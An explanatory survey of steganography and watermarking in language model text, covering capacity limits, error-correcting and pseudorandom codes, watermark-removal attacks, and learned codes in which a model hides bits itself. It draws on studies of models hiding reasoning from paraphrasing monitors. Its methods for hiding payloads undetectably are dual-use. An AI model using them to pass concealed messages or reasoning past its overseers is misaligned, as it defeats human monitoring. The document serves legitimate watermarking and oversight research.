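# Error correction and the reliability of hidden messages in language model text

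## What are hidden messages in model text, and what damages them?

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that onlookers do not suspect it exists, whereas encryption conceals only the message's content. Language models make prose a good hiding place because they generate text through a long series of small choices, many of which could have gone another way without anyone noticing. The same property lets companies mark the text their models generate, which is called watermarking. In both cases, someone must later recover the hidden bits from text that has often changed.

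### Where a text has room for hidden bits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods of hiding bits in model text interact with the model only through these next-token probabilities.

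Suppose the text so far is "The meeting was", and the model gives 40% to "short", 40% to "brief" and the rest to everything else. Readers will accept either word. If a writer and a reader have agreed that "short" means 0 and "brief" means 1, the choice passes one bit between them. The payload is the string of bits that a hidden message is meant to deliver, and the carrier is the feature of the text that holds the payload. Here the carrier is wording, which is a surface carrier. A writer could instead use a meaning-level carrier, such as the choice between mentioning the meeting's length and mentioning its location. The bit would then survive someone swapping "short" for "brief". *AliMark* (2026) describes a family of watermarks that use the meaning of sentences so that they can survive this kind of rewording.

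Some positions in a text offer almost no choice of what comes next, such as the one after "The capital of France is". Entropy measures the amount of choice in bits. Two equally likely options give one bit, and a forced option gives zero. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, computed the entropy of answers by Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open model of the time. Answers to general instructions held about 783 bits on average, and answers to math questions about 521. The math answers were also shorter, and both sets come to a little over 0.6 bits per character. This rate is a rough ceiling on what a writer could hide without disturbing the model's probabilities. The amount that can survive damage is lower and is limited by the channel capacity, which is the most information per transmitted symbol that any code can deliver reliably through a given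 kind of noise.

### Steganography and watermarking

Steganography is usually explained with a 1984 puzzle by Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape by letter, and a warden, Eve, reads everything they send. If Eve suspects anything, she stops their letters. In the language-model version, Alice and Bob share a secret key, a model and a prompt. Alice's program turns the key, the prompt and the payload into an innocent-looking text, and Bob's program reverses the process to recover the payload.

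A company can watermark its model's text to recognize it later. Companies are now adopting watermarks partly because the EU AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Uuk (2026) reported in August, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that Anthropic had set out how it will mark Claude's text. In October, OpenAI laid out a phased plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is an older production system, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). It changes only the sampling step, and its detector does not need to run the model.

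Most watermarks carry very little information. A zero-bit watermark is a keyed statistical mark that shows only whether a text came from a given model. A multi-bit watermark also carries a payload, such as a user number or a timestamp. Steganography usually aims for more bits per text and, as Roger and Greenblatt note, has often been less resistant to tampering. In steganography, the sender and receiver both need the key, whereas a watermark's owner can keep the detection key private or publish it so that anyone can check a text.

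False alarms matter far more to the company than to Bob. A detector may scan huge numbers of human-written documents, and every wrong flag could lead to an accusation. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI tunes its detector to a false-positive target of 1%. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) does not require a steganography scheme to guarantee a low false-positive rate. That seems reasonable, because Bob is expecting a message. If he decodes a text that doesn't contain one, he gets gibberish and can ignore it.

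Researchers disagree about whether a watermark also has to be invisible. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) treats undetectability as unimportant as long as the text is as good as unmarked text, while Lin and colleagues make it a core requirement. Lin and colleagues also show that a steganography scheme becomes a watermark if the program hides the same fixed message in every block of text and the detector flags the text whenever any block decodes. This connection is a good reason to expect measurements on watermarks to be relevant to hidden messages in general.

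Both kinds of system normally rely on a separate program to hide the bits. With a learned code, the model hides them itself, using a method it acquired through training or worked out on its own.

### One payload from writer to reader

To send a payload such as 10110010, an encoder writes a text that carries it, the text may change on the way, and a decoder tries to recover the eight bits. Noise can enter at every stage. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests of this process, the encoder received a user's question and a random string of bits and wrote an answer, a second model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder guessed the string.

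Sampling damages a hidden message while the encoder is still writing the text. Lin and colleagues give an example, adapted from Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), for a simplified model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. Let p be the model's own probability of writing 1. If the code bit is 1, the encoder writes 1 with probability p + min(p, 1 − p). If the code bit is 0, it writes 1 with probability p − min(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.5, the encoder always writes the right bit. When p is 0.9, it is always right if the code bit is 1, but if the code bit is 0, it wrongly writes 1 four times in five. These errors result from keeping the model's own probabilities unchanged. If the code bits are 0 and 1 equally often, the text still has a 1 in 90% of such positions, as it would without a hidden message.

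The next source of damage is tokenization. The text is sent as characters, so the reader has to split it into tokens again and may split it differently than the writer did. This is called tokenization ambiguity. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) give the example of a model that generates "no" and "body" as two tokens, which the reader's software then reads as the single token "nobody".

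Some decoders must also rerun the model to recover the probabilities behind each choice, and the recovered values may not match the originals exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, explains that such sums change with the graphics chip, batch size and number format. They also change when the decoder scores a finished text in one pass but the writer generated it token by token. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes the same problem in data compression, where tiny deviations can grow into large differences in a model's predictions.

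In many schemes, each decoding step depends on all the earlier ones, so a single misread token can make the decoder misread the rest of the message. This loss of alignment between writer and reader is called desynchronization. A detector that never runs the model, like SynthID-Text's, avoids errors in the model's probabilities, but it still has to split the text into tokens correctly.

All of this can happen when nobody touches the text, and editing or paraphrase can add further damage. An editor changes words here and there, or pastes marked text into a longer unmarked document. A paraphraser rewrites everything while trying to keep the meaning. *StealthInk* (2025) tests pasting and paraphrase separately. The distinction matters because pasting leaves stretches of the original intact, while a paraphrase can disturb a surface carrier everywhere. No scheme can withstand every alteration because,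 as *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* observes, someone who knows the language well enough could write a good text without consulting the marked model. Christ and Gunn therefore define robustness against particular kinds of change, such as deleting and substituting tokens.

### Four kinds of error

Whatever the cause, damage to the string 10110010 takes one of four basic forms, or a mixture of them:

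- Substitution: the reader gets 10100010, with the fourth bit flipped.
- Erasure: the reader gets 101?0010 and knows that the fourth bit is missing.
- Insertion: the reader gets 101110010, with an extra 1 after the second bit.
- Deletion: the reader gets 1110010, with the second bit gone and no sign of where the gap is.

An erasure is the mildest of these, because the reader knows which position to distrust. Deletions and insertions are the worst, because they shift the bits that follow. If the decoder compares 1110010 with the original position by position, four bits are wrong and the eighth is missing, although the noise removed only one bit. The same thing happens to tokens in the "nobody" example, where two positions become one. Many classic error-correction methods can fix flipped bits but not shifted ones.

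### Repairing errors with extra bits

MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses a noisy disk drive to introduce the problem. The drive passes each bit correctly with probability 1 − f. The simplest remedy is to send every bit three times, sending a 1 as 111. The reader takes the majority, so 101 is still read correctly as 1, but 100 is misread as 0.

The extra transmitted bits are redundancy, and a rule for adding them so that a limited number of errors can be corrected is an error-correcting code. If each transmitted bit flips independently with probability f, the three-copy rule fails when two or three copies flip, with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³. This reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. With five copies, an example in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, three have to flip before the majority is wrong, which reduces the 10% to about 0.9%. But the message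 is five times as long, and the notes describe repetition as inefficient for this reason. Better codes provide more protection with fewer extra bits.

Repetition also helps much less when the channel is very noisy. A majority vote over three copies lowers a 40% error rate only to about 35%. At a 50% error rate it doesn't help at all, because the majority is also wrong half the time.

### Two ways to count errors

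The bit error rate is the share of payload bits that the decoder reads wrongly, and 50% is no better than guessing. Many papers instead report bit accuracy, the share read correctly. Exact match is the share of texts from which the decoder recovers the whole payload correctly. Watermark papers call this message accuracy, and Yan and colleagues use its complement, the message error rate. They also warn that bit error rates need careful interpretation when the decoded string has the wrong length, as it may after an insertion or a deletion.

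Bit accuracy and exact match can differ widely. If the decoder reads 10110010 as 10100010, bit accuracy for that text is 87.5%, but there is no exact match. Suppose 100 texts each carry an eight-bit payload, and the decoder gets 40 of the 800 bits wrong, a bit error rate of 5%. Exact match is 60% if the errors fall in 40 different texts, but 90% if they fall in ten texts with four errors each, perhaps because those ten lost alignment.

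Longer payloads are also more likely to contain errors. With independent errors at the same 5% rate, a decoder would recover about 66% of eight-bit payloads intact (0.95 to the eighth power), but only about 19% of 32-bit ones. A system with 95% bit accuracy may therefore be nearly useless for delivering a user number without redundancy, but adequate with it.

### Why might a learned code fail?

That last possibility suggests that learned codes fail mainly because they lack error correction. On this view, a model hides and reads individual bits fairly well but adds no redundancy, so a few errors spoil the payload. If so, bit error rates should be well below 50%, and adding error correction to the same code should turn a low exact-match rate into a high one.

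One of at least four rival explanations is that the model may have picked the wrong carrier. If it hides bits in wording and a paraphraser replaces that wording, the bit error rate rises to around 50%, and any extra copies in the same wording are lost too.

The text may also have too few usable choices to carry the message. Redundancy makes this worse, because three copies of an eight-bit payload need 24 such choices, and a short factual answer may not contain that many.

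A third possible explanation is that the models lack a shared key. A key keeps outsiders from reading the message, but it can also specify which positions to read and which word counts as a 1. Roger and Greenblatt list shared information of this kind, including the choice of scheme and a random seed, as an advantage that human-written programs may have over models. Two copies of the same model might already agree on some of this because of their shared training, so the explanation is probably stronger for models that were trained separately.

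Finally, the model may make mistakes when applying its code. Roger and Greenblatt note that elaborate schemes can require many serial steps, such as computing hash functions. A language model may not perform these steps as exactly as a program does. An error-correcting code adds more steps, so a model that runs one unaided could introduce new errors while trying to correct old ones.

Imprecise execution is hard to locate from final results. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) argues that checking only whether the right message comes out cannot separate an encoder's failures from a decoder's. A correct message also doesn't prove that the decoder read it from the text. In one test, the researchers altered 58 texts so that each hidden message changed by one character. Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. A decoder that guesses a likely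 message from context would produce this pattern. Random bits are much harder to guess from context, so they are the fairer payload for testing a learned code.

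## How much can a damaged text still carry?

### The limit before any damage

Even in an undamaged text, a writer who keeps the model's own probabilities cannot hide more information than the entropy of the model's choices. Range coding, an old data-compression technique, shows why. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a 16-bit payload, treated as the number 20,219 in a range from 0 to 65,536. The encoder divides this range among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. One candidate has a probability of 65%, so its share runs from 0 to about 42,598. Since 20,219 lies in that share, the encoder writes that token and divides the share among the candidates for the second token. It continues until the remaining range identifies a single number. The decoder recovers 20,219 by running the same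 model and retracing the divisions.

A token with probability p shrinks the range to a fraction p of its size, which determines log₂(1/p) bits of the payload. A token with probability 1/8 determines three bits, the 65% token determines 0.62, and a token with probability 1 determines none. The entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), with each token weighted by its probability.

In this simple form, range coding slightly distorts the model's probabilities. Yan and Murawaki remove the distortion by using the key to generate a fresh random shift at every token. They hid random 128-bit payloads in 1,000 texts generated by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reached 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy. At that rate, 128 bits fit into about 22 tokens. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) had already shown in theory that the rate of hidden bits can come arbitrarily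 close to the entropy.

Encoders therefore have almost no room to improve, and payload size depends on how many choices the model has for each token. Chat models have far fewer than GPT-2. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning typically divided this number by two to five, removing between 1 and 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits to 0.26. The number also tended to shrink as the text went on.

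Some of the remaining entropy is invisible to the reader. If a model can produce "nobody" either as one token or as two, the choice adds entropy to the token sequence but doesn't change the text. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) therefore places the limit at the entropy of the visible text.

A writer who accepts some distortion can exceed the limit. If the model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but a writer who uses both words equally often sends a full bit. Over many texts, an onlooker could notice that the rarer word appears too often. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Silva, Sala and Gabrys, 2024) studies this trade-off between how much information is hidden and how much the model is disturbed.

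### The cost of flipped bits

Suppose that noise flips each transmitted bit independently with probability p. The capacity of this channel is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of a single event that happens with probability p, in this case a flip.

A counting argument explains the formula. A reader who recovers the payload can work out which bits the writer sent and compare them with the bits that arrived to find which ones flipped. The received string must therefore contain enough information to identify both the payload and the pattern of errors. If 13 bits out of 100 flipped, there are about 7 quadrillion possible patterns, and specifying one takes about 53 bits. That leaves at most 47 bits for the payload. In longer strings, the share needed for the error pattern approaches H(0.13), or 55.7%, which leaves at most 44.3% for the payload. Claude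 Shannon proved in 1948 that, with long enough blocks, codes exist that come arbitrarily close to this limit with an arbitrarily low failure rate.

The table applies the formula to a 128-bit payload. Without coding, the chance of an exact match is (1 − p) to the power of 128. The minimum number of transmitted bits for any code is 128 divided by the capacity.

| Bit error rate | Exact match without coding | Fewest transmitted bits | Bit error rate after three-copy voting | Exact match after voting |
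|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 139 | 0.03% | 96% |
| 13% | 2 in 100 million | 289 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 49% | practically nil | 440,000 | 48.5% | practically nil |

The choice of code matters a great deal at a 13% error rate, whereas almost any redundancy helps at 1%. At 13%, three-copy voting uses 384 bits, well above the 289-bit minimum, but delivers the payload intact only about once in 430 texts. Voting would need 19 copies of every bit, or 2,432 bits in total, for a 99% chance of an exact match. The 289-bit minimum strictly applies to long messages, since short codes are less efficient. For a 128-bit payload and the same 99% chance, the usual approximation for short codes gives about 370 bits.

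Delivering a 128-bit payload at a 49% error rate is impractical. Roger and Greenblatt's general answers held about 783 bits of entropy each, so the 440,000 transmitted bits required would fill more than 560 answers, even if the encoder used all of that entropy. Near 50%, halving the distance to pure guessing roughly quadruples the minimum number of transmitted bits, which is about 4,400 at a 40% error rate and 17,700 at 45%. A learned code with 55% bit accuracy transmits some information, but no form of redundancy could make it deliver a 128-bit payload in one ordinary answer.

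The formula also changes which hiding method looks best. *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (Xiong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to several methods after their text had been moderately edited. Arithmetic coding, a close relative of range coding, carried 2.47 bits per token, but its 40% error rate after editing leaves 0.07 bits per token. FSBTS carried 0.48 bits per token and kept 0.36 because its error rate was 4.4%. These are rough estimates, because the paper counts each missing bit as half an error and the formula assumes that errors are independent.

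### Missing bits and shifted bits

Erasures do much less damage than flips because the reader can see which bits are missing. If the noise erases a share e of the bits, the capacity is 1 − e. Even a writer who knew in advance which bits would be erased could use only the rest, and good codes do almost as well without that knowledge. A 128-bit payload needs about 147 transmitted bits when 13% are erased and about 251 when 49% are erased. It needs about 440,000 when 49% are flipped.

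A text with deletions can never carry more than a text with erasures at the same rate. *Tutorial on algebraic deletion correction codes* (2019) points out that anyone with the erasure output can produce the deletion output by removing the marks that show where symbols were lost.

Nobody has found an exact formula for the capacity with deletions, although the problem is nearly sixty years old. With flips, each bit can be analyzed separately because the reader knows which received bit corresponds to which transmitted bit. Deletions remove that correspondence and make the uncertainty depend on neighboring bits, so a full analysis has to consider whole sequences. For example, a received 0 could have come from 00 through the loss of either bit, but from 01 only through the loss of the second. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) narrows the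 capacity to within 0.0095 bits at every deletion rate. Papailiopoulos worked with AI agents that developed the proofs. The next table compares these bounds with the formulas for erasures and flips.

| Noise | Capacity at a 10% rate | Fewest bits for a 128-bit payload | Capacity at a 50% rate | Fewest bits for a 128-bit payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasures | 0.90 | 142 | 0.50 | 256 |
| Deletions | 0.567–0.572 | 224–226 | 0.115–0.130 | 983–1,118 |
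| Flips | 0.53 | 241 | 0 | impossible |

By this measure, deletions are slightly less harmful than flips at 10%, and far less harmful at 50%. Most of the information is still in the shifted bits after a deletion, and a decoder that searches for the right alignment can recover it. For a decoder that compares strings position by position, a single deletion can ruin everything after it. When deletions are rare, the capacity is close to 1 − H(d), where d is the deletion rate, according to earlier work cited in *Bounds on the Capacity of Random Insertion and Deletion-Additive Noise Channels* (2011). The loss of H(d) makes sense because the reader again has to work out where the errors are.

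Such a decoder is hard to build, and Papailiopoulos's result does not include an efficient code that reaches these rates. For mixtures of insertions, deletions and flips, researchers have only bounds. Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving pieces of the message fixed addresses. In Xiong and colleagues' system, a misread sentence could yield too many or too few bits and shift everything after it, so they assigned each sentence its own numbered blocks. A misread sentence then damages only those blocks, and the decoder treats missing blocks as erasures.

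### Why codes fail abruptly

An error-correcting code selects a small set of valid strings that differ from one another in many positions. The decoder receives a damaged string and looks for the nearest valid one. If there are few enough errors, it recovers exactly the string the writer sent. With more errors, a different valid string may be nearer, and the decoder then either reports a failure or returns a completely different payload.

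In long blocks, a small increase in the error rate can take a decoder from usually succeeding to usually failing, because the number of errors stays close to its average. Suppose a code can correct at most 100 flipped bits in a block of 1,000. At an 8% error rate, a block has 80 flips on average, and the decoder succeeds about 99% of the time. At 12%, the average is 120, and the decoder succeeds only about 3% of the time.

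Adding redundancy can increase the error rate. Xiong and colleagues tested the steganography method ADG with and without an error-correcting layer designed mainly to recover missing pieces of text. After moderate editing, the error rate was 38.5% without the layer and 49.4% with it, because too many of the pieces that arrived were wrong and the decoder used them to reconstruct others. The layer also reduced the payload from 1.36 to 0.45 bits per token. Adding a code to a learned system could fail in the same way, so a low exact-match rate after coding does not show that the bits were random before error correction.

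### Bursts, scattered errors and confidence

The effect of a given average error rate can vary greatly with where the errors fall. Suppose ten of the 1,000-bit blocks contain 800 flips in total. With 80 flips in each block, the decoder repairs all ten. If two blocks have 400 flips each, it loses both, and the redundancy in the other eight goes unused. Rewriting only one paragraph causes a burst of errors like this, and so does a temporary loss of alignment.

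The usual remedy for bursts of errors is interleaving, which shuffles the transmitted bits so that neighbors in the text belong to different blocks. A burst then does a little damage to many blocks instead of destroying a few. The reader must know the shuffle order and wait for the whole text before decoding. Interleaving doesn't help if the damage covers the entire text.

In principle, errors in bursts leave more capacity than scattered errors at the same average rate, because their locations take less information to describe. A run of 40 errors needs only a start and a length, while 40 separate errors need 40 locations. A code designed for bursts can exploit this, but interleaving loses the advantage by making the errors look scattered.

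A decoder can also make fewer errors by tracking how likely each bit is to be correct. Suppose it has three copies of a bit. One copy is 99% likely to be a 1, and the other two are each 60% likely to be a 0. A majority vote gives 0. But the first copy gives odds of 99 to 1 for a 1, while the other two together give odds of only 2.25 to 1 for a 0. If errors in the copies are independent, 1 is the better answer by about 44 to 1.

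Text that carries a hidden message has many such differences in confidence. In the simplified model whose only tokens are 0 and 1, consider a position where the model's own probability of writing 1 is 0.9. A 0 in the text proves that the code bit was 0, but a 1 favors a code bit of 1 by only five to four. A decoder that reads each token as the code bit is wrong 40% of the time at such positions. If it also treats all its readings as equally doubtful, the capacity is 0.029 bits per position. Using the difference in confidence raises this to about 0.108. The decoder needs the model's probabilities to do this, so a detector that never runs the model loses the gain.

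### Can someone always erase the message?

So far, the noise has had a fixed rate, but an attacker can keep adding noise until no detector works. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin toss, half the bits change on average and the new string is unrelated to the old one. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved that this limit applies even to a zero-bit watermark. If the code uses q different symbols and an attacker may change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols in a string, no detector can reliably catch tampered strings without also flagging random ones. The limit is half for bits and about 94% for an alphabet of 16 symbols. They also constructed codes that work at any rate below it. The result concerns symbols in a code, so it does not establish how many words an attacker must change or whether the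 text would still be any good.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a strong watermark, one that nobody can remove without noticeably harming the text, is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt at least as well as the original. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

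The attack is a random walk through the good answers. The attacker replaces a short stretch of text, keeps the new version if the judge rates it good enough, and otherwise tries again from the previous version. After enough accepted steps, the walk has "mixed", meaning that the chance of ending at any particular text no longer depends on where the walk began. Neither the judge nor the random changes depend on the secret key, so the final text doesn't depend on it either. The detector is therefore no more likely to flag this text than any other unmarked text, which a useful detector rarely flags.

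The main theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about half of one minus the false-positive rate, or 45% for a detector with a 10% false-positive rate. The rate is halved because the theorem assumes good mixing only from starting texts of at least median quality. If mixing also works from nearly all worse starting texts, the success rate for the same detector approaches 90%. In a trial on 200-token news articles by Llama2-7B, the attack pushed the average scores of three watermarks below a common detection threshold. GPT-4, as an independent judge, preferred the originals only slightly.

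The proof can fail in several places. Some prompts have only one good answer, which the attacker cannot change without making it worse, but Zhang and colleagues note that such answers leave no room for a watermark either. More seriously, good answers may fall into separate groups that small edits cannot connect without passing through bad answers. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits. Many of the stories in between would be incoherent, and a strict judge would reject them.

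Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested both assumptions. They took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the walks had not mixed. Against human ratings, the best automated judge of quality reached an F1 score of only 77%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded damaged texts.

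These results undermine the claim that removal is inevitable, but they do not show that watermarks are safe. A text can lose its watermark and still keep traces of its origin, such as its subject or the names of its characters. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of attempts, or 49% after adjustment for quality. Complete mixing guarantees success, but an attacker may succeed without it. The judges were models from 2024, and today's stronger models probably make the first assumption more realistic.

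*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection for program code, arguing from computability theory that no judge can verify in general whether a program does what a prompt describes. The proof therefore fails for code, though an attacker who only needs one program to pass a set of tests may still succeed.

The argument also applies to a payload carried by meaning if the attacker is free to change the content. Francati and colleagues describe the edits in the random walk as preserving meaning, but Zhang and colleagues require only that quality stay the same. Under that weaker requirement, an attacker can replace an essay with a different one that would get the same grade. If a note hides a bit in whether it mentions a meeting's length or its location, the attacker can swap one for the other. Once the walk has fully mixed, the final text has no connection to the payload, so the capacity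 is zero and redundancy cannot help.

The argument does not apply if the person changing the text has to keep its content. Someone who paraphrases a report for colleagues, for example, cannot change its facts. Every version this person may write carries the same meaning-level payload, so the walk can never reach a version with a different one. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that faithful paraphrase will destroy the message.

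Hiding bits in the meaning of whole sentences may leave much less room, however. Xiong and colleagues' own system does this and carries 0.14 bits per token with threefold redundancy. At that rate, a 128-bit payload takes about 900 tokens, compared with 22 for an unprotected payload hidden in GPT-2's wording.

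## Can redundancy be added without leaving a pattern?

### How an observer finds repeated bits

Redundancy makes some transmitted bits predictable from others, and an observer who notices the relation can infer that the text carries a message. If a writer sends the payload 10110010 three times in a row, bits 1, 9 and 17 agree, as do bits 2, 10 and 18, and so on. In a random 24-bit string, three given bits agree a quarter of the time, so all eight groups would agree in only one string out of 65,536.

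Encrypting the payload before making three copies of it doesn't hide the repetition, because the encrypted copies still match. Noise hides the match only until an observer has enough text. If sampling flips 40% of the bits, two copies of a bit agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. An observer who knows which words stand for 0 and 1 can compare 10,000 pairs and expect 5,200 matches. Random text would produce at least that many matches about once in 30,000 trials.

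A writer could disguise the copies with a mask, a random string shared with the reader that determines which bits to flip before sending. A fresh mask for every text hides the pattern completely, but the writer and reader must agree on which mask belongs to which text, and the reader can no longer decode if they lose count. Reusing one mask makes the pattern appear across texts instead. As Christ and Gunn explain in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, every text then leans toward the same bit at the same position, so certain words might become more common at the start of every answer. A large stock of masks makes this harder to notice, but the reader has to try them all.

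Several earlier watermarks avoid the bookkeeping by computing each bit from the ones just before it with a keyed function. A single error spoils every computation that includes the wrong bit. If the function uses the previous 20 bits, the scheme tolerates only error rates well below one in 20. Sequences of 20 bits also start to repeat after about a thousand codewords (the strings that a code transmits), and the repeats expose correlations. Using more previous bits delays the repeats but makes the scheme tolerate even fewer errors.

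### Secret parity checks

A pseudorandom error-correcting code is designed to avoid this trade-off. Its codewords look like random bits to any observer who lacks the key and has feasible computing power, even one who collects many of them. A decoder with the key can still recognize a codeword after a fixed share of its bits has changed.

Christ and Gunn build such a code from parity checks. A parity check names a few positions and requires an even number of 1s among them. Here is a toy key for eight-bit strings:

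- positions 1, 4 and 6
- positions 2, 3 and 8
- positions 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 6 and 7

The string 11000101 passes all four checks. If noise flips its fourth bit, it becomes 11010101 and fails only the check on positions 1, 4 and 6. Of the 256 possible strings, sixteen pass all four checks, and any two positions match in exactly eight of those sixteen. Comparing positions, which exposed the repeated payload, therefore reveals no pattern here.

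Four checks are too few to be useful, since almost a third of random strings pass at least three of them. The full scheme uses thousands:

1. A setup program draws a long list of random checks, each with the same small number of positions, and one fixed mask. The list is the decoder's secret.
2. The encoder picks a random string that passes every check, flips some of its bits at random and applies the mask.
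3. The sampler writes a text that leans toward the resulting bits while keeping the model's own probabilities.
4. The decoder reads the bits from the text, removes the mask and counts the checks that pass. A random string passes about half, and a damaged codeword passes more.

The deliberate errors in step 2 protect the key. Without them, an observer with enough codewords could find the checks by solving linear equations. The mask prevents a false alarm, because a string of zeros would otherwise pass every check.

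A check passes if an even number of its positions are wrong. If each bit is wrong with probability p and a check has t positions, it passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

The table applies this formula to a code with 18,432 bits and 17,510 checks. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this size for texts of 1,024 tokens. A random string passes 8,755 of the checks on average, with a standard deviation of about 66.

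| Positions per check | Possible checks for an observer to try | Extra passes with 10% of bits wrong | Extra passes with 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 10¹² | 4,483 | 1,891 |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1,836 | 245 |
| 14 | 6 × 10⁴⁸ | 385 | 7 |

Christ and Gunn's decoder requires about 1,522 extra passes at this size. The number of positions per check, t, sets the trade-off between redundancy and concealment. With three positions, the code survives a 20% error rate, but a computer can search for the checks by trying a trillion combinations. With 14, that search is infeasible, but the decoder no longer works at a 20% error rate. Christ and Gunn compromise by letting t grow with the logarithm of the code's length.

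So far, the decoder can detect only that a codeword is present, which is enough for a zero-bit watermark. The writer could encode a payload by using one codeword for every 1 and a random string for every 0, but this would require a very long text. A more efficient method sends only a short random seed this way. Writer and reader both expand the seed into a long mask, which hides an ordinary error-correcting code carrying the payload. The ratio of payload bits to transmitted bits then no longer shrinks as the message grows.

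### What the concealment rests on

Nobody has proved that the checks are hard to find. Christ and Gunn rely on the assumed difficulty of two problems that no one has found an efficient way to solve. In learning parity with noise, a program sees many random parity sums of a secret string, with a fixed share of the answers flipped, and must distinguish these answers from coin tosses. In the planted XOR problem, it must tell whether a random-looking collection of strings obeys one hidden rule linking a few positions. The code is secure if no program can solve either problem in time polynomial in the length n. It is also secure, whether or not the planted XOR problem is hard, if no program can solve learning parity with noise in about 2 to the power of √n steps.

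Codes that correct a fixed share of errors seem to need specialized assumptions like these. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) proves that general-purpose cryptographic tools are not enough to build such a code if they are used without regard to their inner workings, even when writer and reader share a private key. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) note in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that every known construction can be distinguished from random strings in quasipolynomial time. This grows only somewhat faster than polynomial time, so the security margin is much smaller than for ordinary encryption.

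In return, the code can handle any fixed share of flipped bits below one half, if the errors do not depend on the key. It also extends to random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. Standard codes for deletions insert regular markers, which would be visible. Christ and Gunn instead represent each bit by the majority in a random block. A 1 might become 01101 and a 0 might become 10010, so the bits are not simply repeated in visible runs. After a few deletions, the reader cuts the string into equal blocks that roughly match the originals, and most blocks still have the correct majority. Each block must contain many more bits than there are blocks, so a code of 1,000 bits would grow to well over a million.

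### Attackers who choose their changes

The guarantee for flipped bits assumes that whoever damages the text has not studied other marked texts. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the code works without that assumption, even if the attacker has seen many codewords or holds the encoding key and chooses which bits to flip. The decoder can still detect a codeword if the attacker flips any share of the bits below one half, but to recover even one payload bit, it needs that share to be below one quarter. The lower limit arises because two codewords for different messages look like unrelated random strings, so they differ in about half their positions. By changing half of those positions, or about a quarter of all bits, an attacker can produce a string equally close to both codewords.

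They also construct an "ideal" code that has the same limit of one quarter and stays secure when the attacker can query both the encoder and the decoder. Its payload grows in proportion to its length, and its binary alphabet suits text because typical models have about one bit of entropy per word. But sampling errors also count toward the limit. In the simplified model with tokens 0 and 1, if every choice were equally lopsided, the text would need about 0.81 bits of entropy per choice to keep sampling errors alone below a quarter.

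None of this covers insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary. One inserted bit shifts everything after it, so most checks use the wrong positions. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025) avoids the shift by making each symbol represent a position. To send 01100100, the encoder writes the symbols 2, 3 and 6 in any order, because those positions hold 1s. Inserting a symbol can add a false 1 and deleting a symbol can remove a real 1, but neither shifts the other bits.

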